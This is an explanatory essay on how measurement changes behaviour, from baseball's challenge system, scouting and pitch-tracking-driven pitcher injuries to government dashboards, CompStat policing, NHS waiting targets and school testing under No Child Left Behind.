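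Over the full 2026 season, players challenged 10,557 calls, or 4.35 per game, and overturned 54 per cent of them, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers were right 59 per cent of the time, batters 49 per cent, and pitchers, who seldom challenged, only 40 per cent. The New York Yankees' manager, Aaron Boone, compared deciding whether to challenge to "a new muscle for players to learn", because a player has about a second to judge both the pitch and whether a challenge is worth the risk at that moment.

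Analysts could soon measure this skill too. The Triple-A model estimates what an average player would have done with the same opportunities, accounting for the pitch's location, the state of the game and the number of challenges left. By its estimate, an average catcher would have won 39 challenges and lost 33 on the pitches that the catcher PJ Higgins received. With Higgins behind the plate, his team won 48 and lost 14.

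Two reasonable metrics can lead a club to give its players opposite advice. Early in the season, the Boston Red Sox gained 0.12 runs per challenge, one of the best averages in the league. But they challenged only 63 times, about half as often as the Minnesota Twins, and their total value was among the three worst. A manager who looked at the average would tell his players to keep being careful, while one who looked at the total would tell them to challenge more, as TSN recommended.

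A low success rate can also reflect good judgement. In Triple-A, batters were right on 36 per cent of their challenges with two strikes against them, when another strike would put them out, and on 51 per cent at other times. They have more to gain from a reversal with two strikes, so it can make sense to challenge a call they are less sure about. A club that rewarded players for their success rate would give them a reason to let some of those calls stand.

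Being good at pitch framing doesn't seem to make a catcher good at challenging. Triple-A data showed no relationship between the two skills among 121 catchers, and the answer in FanGraphs' *Do Catchers Challenge Well Where They Frame Well?* (2026) is no. Sports Info Solutions' *Bad Pitch Framers Lead in ABS Challenge Success* includes the example of Tyler Stephenson of the Cincinnati Reds, who can make up for some of his weak framing with well-timed challenges. Catchers like him lose more borderline strikes, so they have more bad calls to correct. A club that simply counted successful challenges would partly be rewarding poor framing, so a model of each player's opportunities is useful.

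A club choosing a catcher in 2026 could ask how well he challenged calls, a question no major-league club needed to ask in 2025. The question arose from a rule change, and measurements then let clubs compare players. How much this skill matters is still uncertain. The Associated Press reports that the Reds gained 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, while Cleveland lost 13.4, a difference worth about three wins. But several playoff clubs did poorly on challenges, including the Milwaukee Brewers, who ranked 20th and won the World Series.

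### Analysts, and what scouts still add

Clubs now employ many people to ask and answer such questions. In November 2026 Zack Scott, a former general manager of the New York Mets, counted 881 analysts, data scientists, engineers and their managers across the 30 clubs, or about 29 per club. Hoornstra (2026) reports in *MLB's least analytically oriented front office is a 'Moneyball' shocker* that the A's came last with 11, a staff he thinks would probably have been the largest in the league in 2002, when Lewis followed the club. The count leaves out work that clubs buy from outside companies. It indicates how many questions a club can investigate but not how varied those questions are.

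For years after *Moneyball* was published, clubs hired more scouts as well as more analysts. The Ringer found that in 2019 the average club employed 32 per cent more full-time scouts than a decade earlier. The Houston Astros were the exception, cutting theirs from 52 in 2016 to 18 in 2019 and relying more on video and data. Other clubs then cut scouts too. The Conversation, using a broader count, reports that the total fell from 1,909 at the start of the 2019 season to 1,756 by 2021, and that most of those who lost their jobs were older and better paid. In 2023, 17 former scouts sued the league for age discrimination.

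Scouts can lose influence even if their numbers do not fall. In Baseball America's 2025 survey, one scout complained that scouts find the best players, and then senior staff choose the ones they like from the data after watching a player just once. Another said few scouts had any significant influence left. Scouts have an interest in saying so, but they are also well placed to notice when nobody acts on their reports.

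Some of the best testimony in favour of scouts comes from people who work with numbers. Sig Mejdal, an analyst who became an assistant general manager of the Baltimore Orioles, told The Ringer that scouts still add "tremendous predictive ability" even after his staff have got all they can from the statistics. Law thinks scouts help most in choosing between players with similar data. An executive at another club explained that a scout may notice when a college player is succeeding with a technique that would fail against major-league opponents, while the statistics reflect only his results.

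The spread of analytics may even make scouts more valuable. When every club has the same measurements, none gains much from them, just as pitch framing became less of an advantage once every club was looking for it. FanGraphs' *Scouting in the Age of Machines* (2026) argues that good scouting can be a competitive advantage in these conditions.

The contrast between scouts and statistics is also less sharp than it sounds. Simmons (2019), in *Scouting and Scoring*, describes how the historian Christopher Phillips came to doubt that the divide was so stark. Scouts have long turned their impressions into numerical grades, and clubs now adjust those grades for each scout's habits before using them in forecasts. Data can also give scouts a reason to take a second look at a player. Michael Plassmeyer, a college pitcher with an ordinary fastball speed and poor results in his first two seasons, learned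 from tracking equipment that his fastball had a high spin rate. He changed where he threw it and had a far better third season. The Seattle Mariners, who then chose him in the fourth round of the 2018 draft, said the tracking data were part of his appeal.

But this only works for players the equipment has measured. In 2019 one widely used radar system covered almost every minor-league park but only 54 top-division colleges. At the Astros, data often determined which amateur players the remaining scouts went to see. A scout who visits only players with promising numbers can reject some of them, but he is unlikely to discover someone the data missed. His club may then conclude that scouts rarely find anyone new.

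A club could guard against this by letting scouts spend part of their time on players its model ranks low or doesn't cover, and recording how those players turn out. But Kiley McDaniel, who has worked for four clubs, told Lindbergh that judging a scout's reports on young players takes at least four or five years, and by then the scout may have been promoted or fired.

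## What did pitch tracking do to pitchers, and who responded?

A club can measure the speed and spin of a young pitcher's fastball in an afternoon, but it may wait years to learn whether a scout was right about him. The tracking systems that let analysts value pitch framing also record how each pitch leaves the pitcher's hand and moves toward the plate. Clubs have used these records to find and train better pitchers, which may have encouraged pitchers to throw in ways that damage their arms.

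### Grading a pitch

The traditional measure of a pitcher is his earned run average (ERA), the number of runs he allows per nine innings, not counting runs that result from fielding errors. ERA still depends partly on luck and on how good his fielders are. Cameras and radar measure the pitch itself, including its speed, its spin, how far it moves up, down or sideways, and where the pitcher releases it. People in baseball call these qualities together "stuff".

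Statistical models turn the measurements into grades, and FanGraphs publishes the grades from several of these models. Stuff+ uses only a pitch's physical characteristics and sets the average at 100. Location+ grades only where the pitch goes, and Pitching+ uses both. PitchingBot estimates the likely outcomes of a pitch and combines them into a grade from 20 to 80, the scale scouts use. Its creator, Cameron Grove, now works for a major-league club.

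With a grade, a pitcher can find out whether a new grip has improved his slider before he tries it on a batter. He can also start asking how to improve the grade. *Weapons of Best Production*, a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to predict which change to a pitcher's set of pitches would raise his Stuff+ the most. A higher Stuff+ should usually help him get batters out too. But none of the inputs FanGraphs lists measures strain on the arm, so two identical pitches get the same grade even if one is more likely to tear a ligament.

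### From contracts to high schools

Clubs began to pay more for speed. Baseball Prospectus compared free-agent starting pitchers' contracts with their performance the year before. From 2008 to 2013, an extra mile per hour on a pitcher's fastball was associated with about $0.6 million more in annual pay, and from 2014 with about $1.4 million more. By the end of the decade, an extra mile per hour was associated with a larger increase in pay than a one-run improvement in ERA, though that comparison depends on the units, as did the one between on-base percentage and slugging. Zack Wheeler signed for $118 million in the winter of 2019 with a fairly ordinary ERA and a 97-mile-per-hour fastball.

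The figures for single years are noisy, but clubs had a sound reason to pay for pitch speed. A pitcher's speed changes little from one season to the next, and it can predict his future results about as well as his past results do. Clubs were asking less about a pitcher's past results and more about his likely future ones.

Pitchers responded by training for what clubs wanted. At Tread Athletics, a private training company in North Carolina, coaches analyse every pitch on screen to refine a player's grip and work out which of his pitches go well together. Brian Bannister helped introduce such methods at the Boston Red Sox and San Francisco Giants, then became the Chicago White Sox's director of pitching. He has grown sceptical of the drive to optimize everything. In Scientific American's *How Baseball Got Faster but Riskier*, he says that analytics disrupt any industry: "They distort the game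 and reprioritize things."

Amateurs copied the professionals. In December 2024 Major League Baseball published a report on pitcher injuries, which the league summarized in *MLB releases report on injuries to pitchers* (2024). One college coach told its researchers, "The last thing that goes on someone's recruitment profile is ERA." He said the profiles are all about speed, spin rate and vertical movement. Recruiters have some reason to prefer these measures, because 95 miles per hour (about 153 kilometres per hour) is the same speed everywhere, while a teenager's ERA depends on the batters he faces.

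Matthew Boyd, a Chicago Cubs pitcher, got batters out in college without throwing especially hard. In the Associated Press article *No easy answers for slowing down rising level of pitching injuries*, he recalls people he trusted telling him that getting outs would take him to the major leagues, but "velocity's going to get you drafted". At one showcase for top high-school players, the number who threw at least 95 miles per hour rose from three in 2018 to 36 in 2024. The 2018 figure was unusually low, but 36 is still more than six times the 2014 to 2019 average of 5.6.

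Coaches were interested in speed before pitch tracking, and used radar guns long before 2008. Pitch tracking added measurements of spin and movement, and gave clubs better evidence of how much all three were worth.

### What the injury figures show

Major-league clubs placed pitchers on the injured list 212 times in 2005 and 485 times in 2024. The days those pitchers missed rose from 13,666 to 32,257. The average absence hardly changed, from 64 days to 67, so the increase came from more frequent injuries rather than longer ones. The number of Tommy John operations, which rebuild a ligament in the elbow, also rose among major- and minor-league players, from 104 in 2010 to a peak of 314 in 2020, then fell to 281 in 2024.

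According to Sports Illustrated's *MLB Internal Report Suggests New Pitching Rules to Curtail Injuries*, the number of days pitchers lost to injury more than doubled after 2015, so most of the increase since 2005 must have come while clubs were paying more for speed. That timing is consistent with pitch tracking having contributed, but clubs changed many other things in the same period, including how they train and rest pitchers.

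The league's researchers interviewed more than 200 people, including surgeons, former pitchers, coaches and club executives. Most blamed injuries on a combination of higher pitch speeds, the pursuit of better stuff and maximum effort on every pitch. Glenn Fleisig, the league's adviser on injury research, was encouraged by their agreement but warned that "the survey does not prove what the issues are". People in the same industry can share a mistaken explanation.

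Fleisig's earlier research had linked arm injuries to overuse. A generation of pitchers had grown up playing all year and reached professional baseball with damaged arms. The league responded by helping write workload guidelines for young players. Some experts now suspect limiting workloads can backfire, because a pitcher who expects to throw only a few innings has no reason to save his strength.

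The recent trend is less alarming than the long-term one. Between 2017 and 2024, injured-list placements before Opening Day rose by 82 per cent, but placements during the season rose by only 17 per cent and have fallen since 2021. Many interviewees suspected winter training, when pitchers try to gain speed or learn new pitches. A rule change may explain part of the fall. According to TribLive, the league raised a pitcher's minimum stay on the list from 10 days to 15 in 2022, which gave clubs less reason to use it for minor injuries. The minimum was also 15 days before 2017, so the change doesn't distort the comparison between 2005 and 2024.

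Newer studies connect injuries to individual pitchers' measurements. In *Factors Associated With Cumulative Shoulder and Elbow Injury Burden*, Dillon, Mastroianni and colleagues (2026) examined 1,445 major-league pitchers from 2015 to 2025. After adjusting for workload and role, they found that pitchers with faster fastballs, more fastball spin or more strikeouts spent more days on the injured list. This may partly reflect how clubs treat good pitchers. A club has more reason to keep an injured star for a year than a weak pitcher, and a pitcher who is released adds no more days to the total.

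*Pitch-Specific Advanced Analytic and Pitch-Tracking Risk Factors for Ulnar Collateral Ligament Injuries* (2025) compared 115 pitchers who had elbow surgery with 230 similar pitchers who hadn't. The surgery group threw harder, but their pitches didn't move more overall, and their Stuff+ grades were clearly different only for changeups, a type of slower pitch. They also had better Location+ grades on several pitches. Aiming well shouldn't tear a ligament, so better pitchers may be more likely to have surgery for reasons other than strain. The evidence linking surgery to speed is therefore stronger than the evidence linking it to stuff in general.

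Tracking data might also help clubs prevent injuries. In a smaller study, *Pitch-Tracking Risk Factors and Warning Signs for Ulnar Collateral Ligament Injuries* (2026), 78 pitchers who later had surgery had been less consistent in speed and release point the season before than similar pitchers. They also lost speed over their last five outings before going on the injured list. A club could check for these signs every week, but it would need to know how many healthy pitchers also show them.

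### Why no club stops alone

Clubs pay injured players, so they have a financial reason to care about injuries. In a second study, *Injury and Economic Burden of Shoulder and Elbow Injuries*, Dillon and colleagues estimate that shoulder and elbow injuries to pitchers cost clubs $3.33 billion in salaries between 2015 and 2025, or about $10 million per club per year. Clubs still haven't given up hard throwing, and a hypothetical example suggests why.

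Suppose a club that trains its pitchers to throw harder gains wins worth $10 million a year, all at other clubs' expense, and pays $4 million more for injuries. The extra strikeouts also make games duller, and the lost fan interest costs the league $15 million, spread evenly over its 30 clubs.

| Effect on a club, in millions of dollars | Wins | Injuries | Duller games | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
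| It alone throws harder | +10 | −4 | −0.5 | +5.5 |
| All 30 clubs throw harder | 0 | −4 | −15 | −19 |

Every club has a reason to start, but once they all do, the extra wins cancel out and each club is $19 million worse off than if none had. A club that then stopped alone would avoid $4.5 million in costs from injuries and dull games but lose wins worth $10 million. This is a collective-action problem, because each club's best choice for itself leaves them all worse off.

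The table leaves out the harm to pitchers, who face a similar problem. One former pitcher told the league's researchers that other players overtake those who don't refine their pitches in the winter. The report says pitchers accept the risk because the style that injures them is "economically rewarded". Some players are injured before they leave amateur baseball. In 2024, clubs drafted 35 players in the first ten rounds who had already had Tommy John surgery, compared with four in 2005.

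Clubs could make some improvements on their own. *Sidearm Deliveries Are Associated With Lower Shoulder and Elbow Injury Burden*, a study of 927 major-league pitchers, found that those who threw from a lower arm angle lost fewer days to injury and still performed well. A computer simulation described in HealthDay's *Major League Pitchers Might Avoid Elbow Injuries by Altering Their Approach* found that a high arm angle and leaning away from the throwing arm put the most load on the elbow ligament, and that small changes might reduce the load without slowing the pitch. If those changes work for real pitchers, a club could adopt them out of self-interest.

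### The league steps in

The league can impose a rule on all 30 clubs at once, and its interests differ from theirs. In *Are analytics making pro sports less fun?* (Sweet, 2026), the Harvard economics lecturer Judd Cramer compares the league to someone who owns 30 McDonald's restaurants. That owner would be delighted if one restaurant found a better way to make french fries, but the league would not be delighted if one club found that it could score more by getting its batters hit by pitches. The league's commissioner, Rob Manfred, has agreed with a club owner who called analytics a "race to nowhere".

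Clubs had used data on where each batter tends to hit the ball to move most of their infielders to that side of the field, a formation called the shift. For the 2023 season, the league restricted the shift by requiring two infielders on each side of second base. It also introduced a pitch clock, which gives the pitcher 15 seconds to throw, or 20 with runners on base, and enlarged the bases to encourage stealing, in which a runner advances without waiting for a hit. Associated Press' *MLB sees a 24-minute decrease in game time to 2:40* reports the results.

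| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a nine-inning game | 3 h 4 min | 2 h 40 min |
| Batting average | .243 | .248 |
| Runs per game, both teams | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Stolen bases | 2,486 | 3,503 |
| Strikeouts | 40,812 | 41,844 |
| Average fastball speed, miles per hour | 93.9 | 94.2 |

Games became shorter and livelier, but pitchers threw harder than ever. Some blamed the pitch clock for injuries because it gives pitchers less time to recover, though the league's report found no link in the data so far.

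Attendance passed 70 million in 2023 for the first time since 2017, according to the league's *Attendance up, game time down in record-setting '23 season* (2023). It had reached nearly 72 million by 2026. The new rules may have helped, but attendance was also recovering from the pandemic, and there is no similar league without the rules for comparison.

The effect of the shift limits is easier to isolate because clubs had used the shift mainly against left-handed batters. *The Effects of Major League Baseball's Ban on Infield Shifts* (Kennedy-Shaffer, 2024) compared how left- and right-handers' results changed between 2022 and 2023 with the bases empty. The share of balls in play that became hits rose from 27.5 to 28.7 per cent for left-handers and from 29.1 to 29.4 per cent for right-handers. The difference suggests that the rule gave left-handers about nine more hits per thousand balls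 in play. The effect lasted into 2024.

That wasn't enough to change the wider trend. The Ringer's *MLB Has a Plan to Prop Up Batting Averages* (2026) reports that the league's batting average fell back to .244 in 2026, its seventh straight year below .250, tying the longest such run on record. That autumn, the league used the Arizona Fall League, a six-week competition for prospects, to test limits on where outfielders can stand. Joe Martinez, a league vice president and former player, called this "a bit of a natural progression" from the infield rule, because clubs now have so much information that their positioning is close to ideal.

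These rules don't make hard throwing less profitable. The injury report recommends considering rules that would, such as ones that encourage starting pitchers to stay in the game longer or limit how easily clubs can replace pitchers on their rosters. The league has tested one such idea in the independent Atlantic League, where a team lost its designated hitter, who bats in the pitcher's place, if its starter didn't complete five innings. In the invented example, any penalty above $5.5 million would make stopping worthwhile for each club. But longer outings could also bring back the overuse that Fleisig worried about earlier.

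Rules can also reward hard throwing by accident. Matthew Trueblood, an editor at the website DiamondCentric, argues that the strike zone shrank when the challenge system arrived in 2026, and that this hurt pitchers who rely on accuracy. He found that fastball speed accounted for 44 per cent of the variation among regular starters in a measure based mainly on strikeouts, walks and home runs, up from 18 per cent in 2025. For ERA, which is based on the earned runs a pitcher actually allows, the share rose only from 12 to 15 per cent.

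### The case for analytics

Supporters of analytics say it has made sport more exciting, mainly because it often leads to more scoring. Sweet cites American football, where teams pass more, and basketball, where they play faster. The argument is weaker for baseball, where scoring is close to its long-term norm but more runs come from home runs and fewer from other hits.

Better measurement has helped many pitchers improve, though. Rob Friedman, who analyses pitching for a large social media audience, told Scientific American that there has never been a better time to be a pitcher. Koco Eaton, the Tampa Bay Rays' team surgeon, agreed, partly because injuries to other pitchers create openings.

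Clubs haven't all settled on one style either. Verducci (2026) writes in *Tom Verducci’s 10 Big Takeaways That Define the 2026 MLB Season* that the best team in each league that year was built on singles, bunts (balls tapped softly into the infield) and stolen bases. *How this year's free-agent starters succeed without high velocity* lists established pitchers such as Chris Bassitt, whose fastball is slower than those of nearly nine in ten major leaguers.

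The league can use analytics too. Kennedy-Shaffer tested the shift rule with public data of the kind clubs use to judge players. He notes that rigorous public studies of rule changes are rare, probably because few people besides the league would benefit from them.

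## Do government dashboards change officials' priorities?

Unlike baseball clubs, which all want to win, police forces and health departments have many aims that are hard to compare, so whoever designs their dashboards has to decide which aims officials will see first. Governments have introduced these tools in some districts, cities or countries and not in others, so researchers can compare officials who had them with officials who didn't.

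### Red rows in Punjab

In Punjab, a Pakistani province of about 100 million people, inspectors are supposed to visit every rural clinic once a month and record which staff are at work. In late 2011 fewer than one clinic in four had received its monthly visit, and at most clinics the doctor in charge was absent during opening hours. Inspectors wrote their findings on paper forms, which were meant to be compiled into monthly reports for senior officials, but this system rarely worked.

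For *Data and Policy Decisions* (2020), Callen, Gulzar and colleagues worked with the province's Department of Health to replace the forms with a smartphone app. The app recorded the time and place of each visit, and inspectors had to photograph everyone they marked as present. It then sent each report to an online dashboard for the health secretary and the senior health official in each district. The researchers randomly chose 18 of 35 districts to get the system.

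They also built a second test into the dashboard. A clinic's row turned red if three or more of its seven staff were missing, a rule only the researchers knew. Clinics with two people missing are probably much like clinics with three, since one person's day off can make the difference. If doctors later attended more often at the clinics with three missing than at those with two, the colour was the likely reason.

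The researchers' own staff then visited clinics unannounced. Among clinics where, 11 to 25 days earlier, an inspector had found two or three people missing, doctors were present on 41.3 per cent of visits to those that had turned red and 23.6 per cent of visits to those that hadn't. Officials said they checked the dashboard about once a week, and the researchers' contacts in government thought the most likely explanation was that senior officials had reprimanded the doctors. Attendance among other staff didn't change.

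The evidence that the colour mattered is good, but the size of the effect is uncertain. This result comes from only 112 clinics, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 34 percentage points. Clinics also tend to do better after an unusually bad day, whatever the dashboard shows. To check for this, Callen and colleagues looked for similar jumps at false thresholds, such as between one and two absences, and found no sign of them. They also looked for an "effect" before the row turned red, but that check was too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the main result.

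Senior officials were already responsible for attendance, so the red rows changed which clinics they asked about rather than giving them a new question. The comparison can't show whether attendance suffered at the other clinics as a result. An official who has time for ten reprimands a week and gives them all to red clinics may let doctors elsewhere stay at home. Across the province, the app had no clear effect on general staff attendance.

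The dashboard changed the inspectors' work for a while. Its opening screen showed the health secretary how districts compared on the share of required inspections they had completed. Six months after the baseline survey, inspectors in districts with the app had visited 52 per cent of clinics in the previous month, compared with 26 per cent elsewhere. After a year the figures were 34 and 24 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. Inspectors with the app reported spending about 50 per cent more time on clinics than other inspectors did. They also reported spending less time inspecting hospitals, though that difference could also be due to chance. If it is real, more than half of the extra time for clinics came from hospitals.

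Punjab later extended this kind of monitoring to more than 3,000 health facilities. *Health Watch*, a page from the province's information technology board, lists the main indicators as staff attendance, medicine stocks and the condition of buildings and equipment. These don't measure how long doctors spend with patients, so a doctor who attends every day but gives each patient one minute would still do well.

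### CompStat and the minor arrest

In 1994 the New York Police Department began holding Compstat meetings. Staff map recent crimes, and the commander of each area has to account for its figures in front of the city's top police and mayoral officials. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) describes these meetings as frequently combative. Commanders who expect hard questions about their numbers have a reason to watch their officers' numbers. Most large American police departments eventually adopted the system, hoping to reduce serious crime and gain more control over patrol officers, who mostly work unobserved.

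Eckhouse's argument starts from a problem that any supervisor of such officers faces. An officer who has spent a month on an investigation that hasn't yet produced results looks the same on paper as one who has spent the month doing nothing. Penalizing officers without results therefore discourages slow investigations as well as idleness.

In an invented example, an officer would get 9 units of satisfaction from sleeping through her shifts, 8 from investigating a string of burglaries and 5 from making drug arrests. The investigation has a 50 per cent chance of producing a visible result, while the arrests always produce one. If she produces no visible result, her expected penalty is the chance that someone checks multiplied by the size of the punishment.

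| How the officer spends her time | No checks | Expected penalty of 4 | Expected penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Investigating burglaries | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Making drug arrests | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If nobody checks on her, the officer sleeps. Moderate pressure gets her working on the burglaries, because that halves her risk of a penalty compared with sleeping. Heavy pressure makes her switch to drug arrests, although she still thinks the burglaries matter more. A department would want to apply moderate pressure, but the right amount differs from officer to officer, and a public grilling is unlikely to provide it.

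To test the argument, Eckhouse studied 47 large-city departments from 1990 to 2013, measuring how each city's figures changed after it adopted CompStat and allowing for national changes from year to year. Outside New York, adoption was associated with at least 3,500 more arrests per city each year for lesser offences, including drug charges, vandalism and disorderly conduct, equal to 12 per cent of the median city's total. Including New York, which has a very large force, raises the average increase to over 20,000. Reported serious crime didn't fall after adoption.

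Both estimates have wide margins of error. Outside New York, the increase in minor arrests could be anywhere from a few hundred to nearly 7,000. The estimate for serious crime is close to zero, but a rise or fall of about 6,000 incidents per city each year would also fit the data. Cities chose when to adopt CompStat, which could bias the estimates, although Eckhouse found no systematic trend in crime beforehand. Her method can also mislead if CompStat's effect grows or fades over time, because it partly compares late adopters with cities that already had the system.

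The arrest figures also don't measure what officers gave up. Some of the extra arrests may have come from officers who would otherwise have been idle, which supporters of CompStat would count as a success. But arrests for minor offences rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of all arrests, so the mix of work changed as well as the amount. Few departments have records that would reveal a loss of trust or of patient investigation. According to Sparrow (2015), in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization*, they usually report crime compared with the previous period, the share of crimes solved, response times, and counts of arrests, citations or searches. Most don't regularly survey residents about their satisfaction with the police.

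CompStat also gave police a reason to change the records. Departments can classify a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning they concluded it didn't happen, which removes it from the crime figures. After cities adopted CompStat, the share of reported rapes classified this way rose by 1.9 percentage points, from an average of 6.8 per cent. Eckhouse found no comparable change for murders or car thefts, so better record-keeping is an unlikely explanation.

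False records can keep officials from asking a question. In 2002, New York police recorded a series of sexual assaults in one neighbourhood as trespassing and other minor offences. Nobody asked whether one man had committed them until he was caught and confessed, and a detective reviewed the earlier complaints.

CompStat's defenders give it much more credit. City Journal's *Compstat and Its Enemies* attributes a 77 per cent fall in New York's crime to the system and calls it the most revolutionary public-sector achievement in 25 years. Crime also fell in many American cities that hadn't yet adopted CompStat, so New York's decline alone can't show how much the meetings contributed. Research by Obed Pasha on small and medium-sized cities found some reduction in crime, though the cities that adopted CompStat seem to have been following a different trend already. It also found a higher risk of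 arrest for Black people, especially young Black people. Both studies suggest that CompStat changed whom the police arrested or for what.

### Faster emergency care, slower follow-ups

In 2001 the English public health service, the NHS, began to publish star ratings, which gave each hospital trust (an organization that runs one or more hospitals) a single score based on about 50 targets. Managers of trusts with poor scores risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this regime "targets and terror".

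One target was that no patient should spend more than four hours in an emergency department. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients stayed longer than that. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, even though more people were coming in. In 2004–05 trusts reported that 96 per cent of patients had been seen within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been.

Hospitals may have neglected something else to achieve this. For example, a hypothetical eye clinic has 100 appointments a week and gives 40 to new patients and 60 to people returning for check-ups. A new target limits how long new patients can wait, and meeting it takes 55 appointments. The clinic accurately reports shorter waits for new patients, but only 45 appointments are left for check-ups, so some people who are slowly losing their sight will wait months longer.

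Bevan and Hood report a real case of effort substitution at a single major hospital. The hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its incident records showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied all 155 English hospital trusts to see whether the four-hour target led them to neglect unmeasured work (effort substitution) or make their figures look better than they were. They found no evidence of either, and waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006.

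Later work is mixed. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a summary from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), describes a study by Graham Cookson in which NHS waiting targets shortened waits at the expense of other measures of quality. OHE reports that, among 161 trusts, those with shorter average waits had more patients return to hospital after going home, perhaps because busy hospitals had discharged some of them too early. But the link could have other causes, such as differences in how ill the patients were.

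*Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, a study of the four-hour target, found that the target distorted doctors' decisions but that patients did better (abstract reproduced in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best*, 2018). The policy cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. Doctors treated people more intensively in the emergency department and admitted more of them to hospital, which was expensive, but deaths fell by 14 per cent. A target can therefore clearly change what professionals do without leaving patients worse off.

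These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the targets covered different things. The four-hour limit applied to nearly everything an emergency department does, and treating one patient quickly makes room for the next. The eye target covered only the start of a patient's care, and every appointment given to a new patient was unavailable to a returning one. Effort substitution is more likely when measured and unmeasured work compete for the same hours.

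Whether a target delays other care also depends on spare capacity. If the invented clinic had money for 15 more appointments a week, it could meet its target without delaying anyone's check-up. Some emergency departments brought in extra staff while their waits were being measured. Others cancelled planned operations, which shifted the burden to patients in another part of the hospital.

The researchers also used different kinds of evidence. Bevan and Hood drew on audits, inquiries and scandals, which show that harm occurred but not how often. Kelman and Friedman used data from every trust, which is better for finding a general pattern but could easily miss 25 patients at one eye clinic. Both accounts can be right if most hospitals coped and a few did serious damage.

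Propper, Sutton and colleagues suggest in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* that targets may work where people widely agree that performance has to improve. Few doctors would defend a nine-hour wait in an emergency department, so a target for shorter waits reinforces a goal they already have.

The target still affected which patients staff attended to first. VoxEU shows a spike in waits of just under four hours at major English hospitals between 2011 and 2013. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, seeing her quickly no longer helps the hospital meet its target, however ill she is.

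### Forty-five minutes a week

Schools make it easier to see where the time for measured work comes from, because the school week is short and teachers can report how they spend it. The US No Child Left Behind law, which took effect in the 2002–03 school year, required annual testing and public reports on whether each school was making adequate progress. For most schools, this depended on reading and maths.

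No Child Left Behind applied to every state at once, but it changed little in states that already had similar systems. Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, used those states as a comparison group for states where such a system was new. Their data came from national surveys between 1994 and 2008 in which teachers reported how many hours they taught each subject.

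The law raised the share of core teaching time that went to maths and English by 3.6 percentage points, or about 45 minutes a week. Total time for core subjects didn't clearly change, so the extra time came from science and social studies. About two-thirds of it went to English, which Dee and colleagues note is odd because earlier research had found that the law improved results in maths but not in reading.

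The surveys also asked principals to pick their most important goals from a list of nine. Before the law, about 87 per cent already put basic skills or academic excellence first, and the law made no detectable difference. A researcher who had asked only about goals would have concluded that priorities hadn't changed, even though pupils were losing science lessons. The question may have missed a shift because so many principals had already given the same answer. Or principals may have kept their goals and changed only their view of how to reach them.

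School districts' accounts suggest a larger change. The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* reports a national survey in which 58 per cent of districts said they had increased time for English since 2001–02, by an average of 141 minutes a week. For maths, 45 per cent reported an average increase of 89 minutes. If the other districts changed nothing, the average increase across all districts was about two hours a week for the two subjects combined, well over twice Dee and colleagues' estimate.

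Part of the difference arises because Dee and colleagues subtract any change that also occurred in states with older systems. The districts may also have exaggerated what the law made them do, since they were describing their own past decisions while the law was being fiercely debated.

Less time for a subject didn't necessarily mean that pupils learned less of it. *Under Pressure*, by Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, compared very similar schools that faced different risks of failing because their states had set different rules. Pressure from the law shifted time towards specialist teachers in the subjects that counted. Yet its effects on achievement in reading, maths and science, and on how much pupils enjoyed learning, were positive or neutral. Children who read better may also learn more from a science book. The results don't cover history or civics, where lost lessons might matter more.

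### The number or the punishment

CompStat, the star ratings and the school law all combined a measure with a threat, so their effects don't show what displaying the measure did by itself. The Punjab experiment comes closest to showing that, because a red row carried no new penalty. But officials could reprimand a doctor at any clinic, red or not, and the doctors knew that a reprimand could lead to a formal inquiry and a pay cut. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a display to existing penalties.

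English ambulance services reported faster responses after an existing target began to carry a penalty. From 1996 they were supposed to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some still managed only about 40 per cent. Managers had no strong reason to meet the target until 2002–03, when it became a key part of their services' star ratings. By the end of that year, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent. Part of the improvement was not real, because Bevan and Hood report that a third of services had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes.

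Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also measured how long patients waited for planned hospital treatment, but unlike England, they didn't publish ratings to shame poor performers or tie the results to penalties. In March 2003 almost no patients on England's waiting list had waited more than a year, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

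Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, in *Naming & Shaming*, studied England and Wales more closely and confirmed that the English policy reduced waits. According to the abstract, English hospitals also seem to have shuffled patients at first to meet specific targets, which made the average wait longer. England introduced publication and the threat of dismissal together, so none of these comparisons can separate the effect of embarrassment from that of fear of losing a job.

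Penalties can also change priorities without any dashboard. *Drive and Wave* examines the Los Angeles police after the Rampart corruption scandal, when formal oversight of officers increased in 1998 and then fell in late 2002. While oversight was high, arrests fell by 40 per cent relative to crime, and arrests for drugs and prostitution fell by almost half. Officers called this "drive and wave". When oversight fell, arrests returned to their old level. The county sheriff's department, which had no such change in oversight, saw no such drop. Minor arrests rose after CompStat made officers answer for producing too little, whereas the Los Angeles officers had to answer for misconduct, so the direction of the change seems to depend on what people can get into trouble for.

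The basis for a reward also matters. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, compared teachers whose incentives depended on objective measures with those whose incentives depended on someone's judgement of their work. Students whose teachers were under the objective scheme did worse on outcomes other than test scores. Teacher attendance rose under the subjective scheme, while teaching quality fell under the objective one. Both groups had something to gain, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. Andrabi and Brown attribute most of it to how noisy each basis for payment was and how much it distorted teachers' effort.

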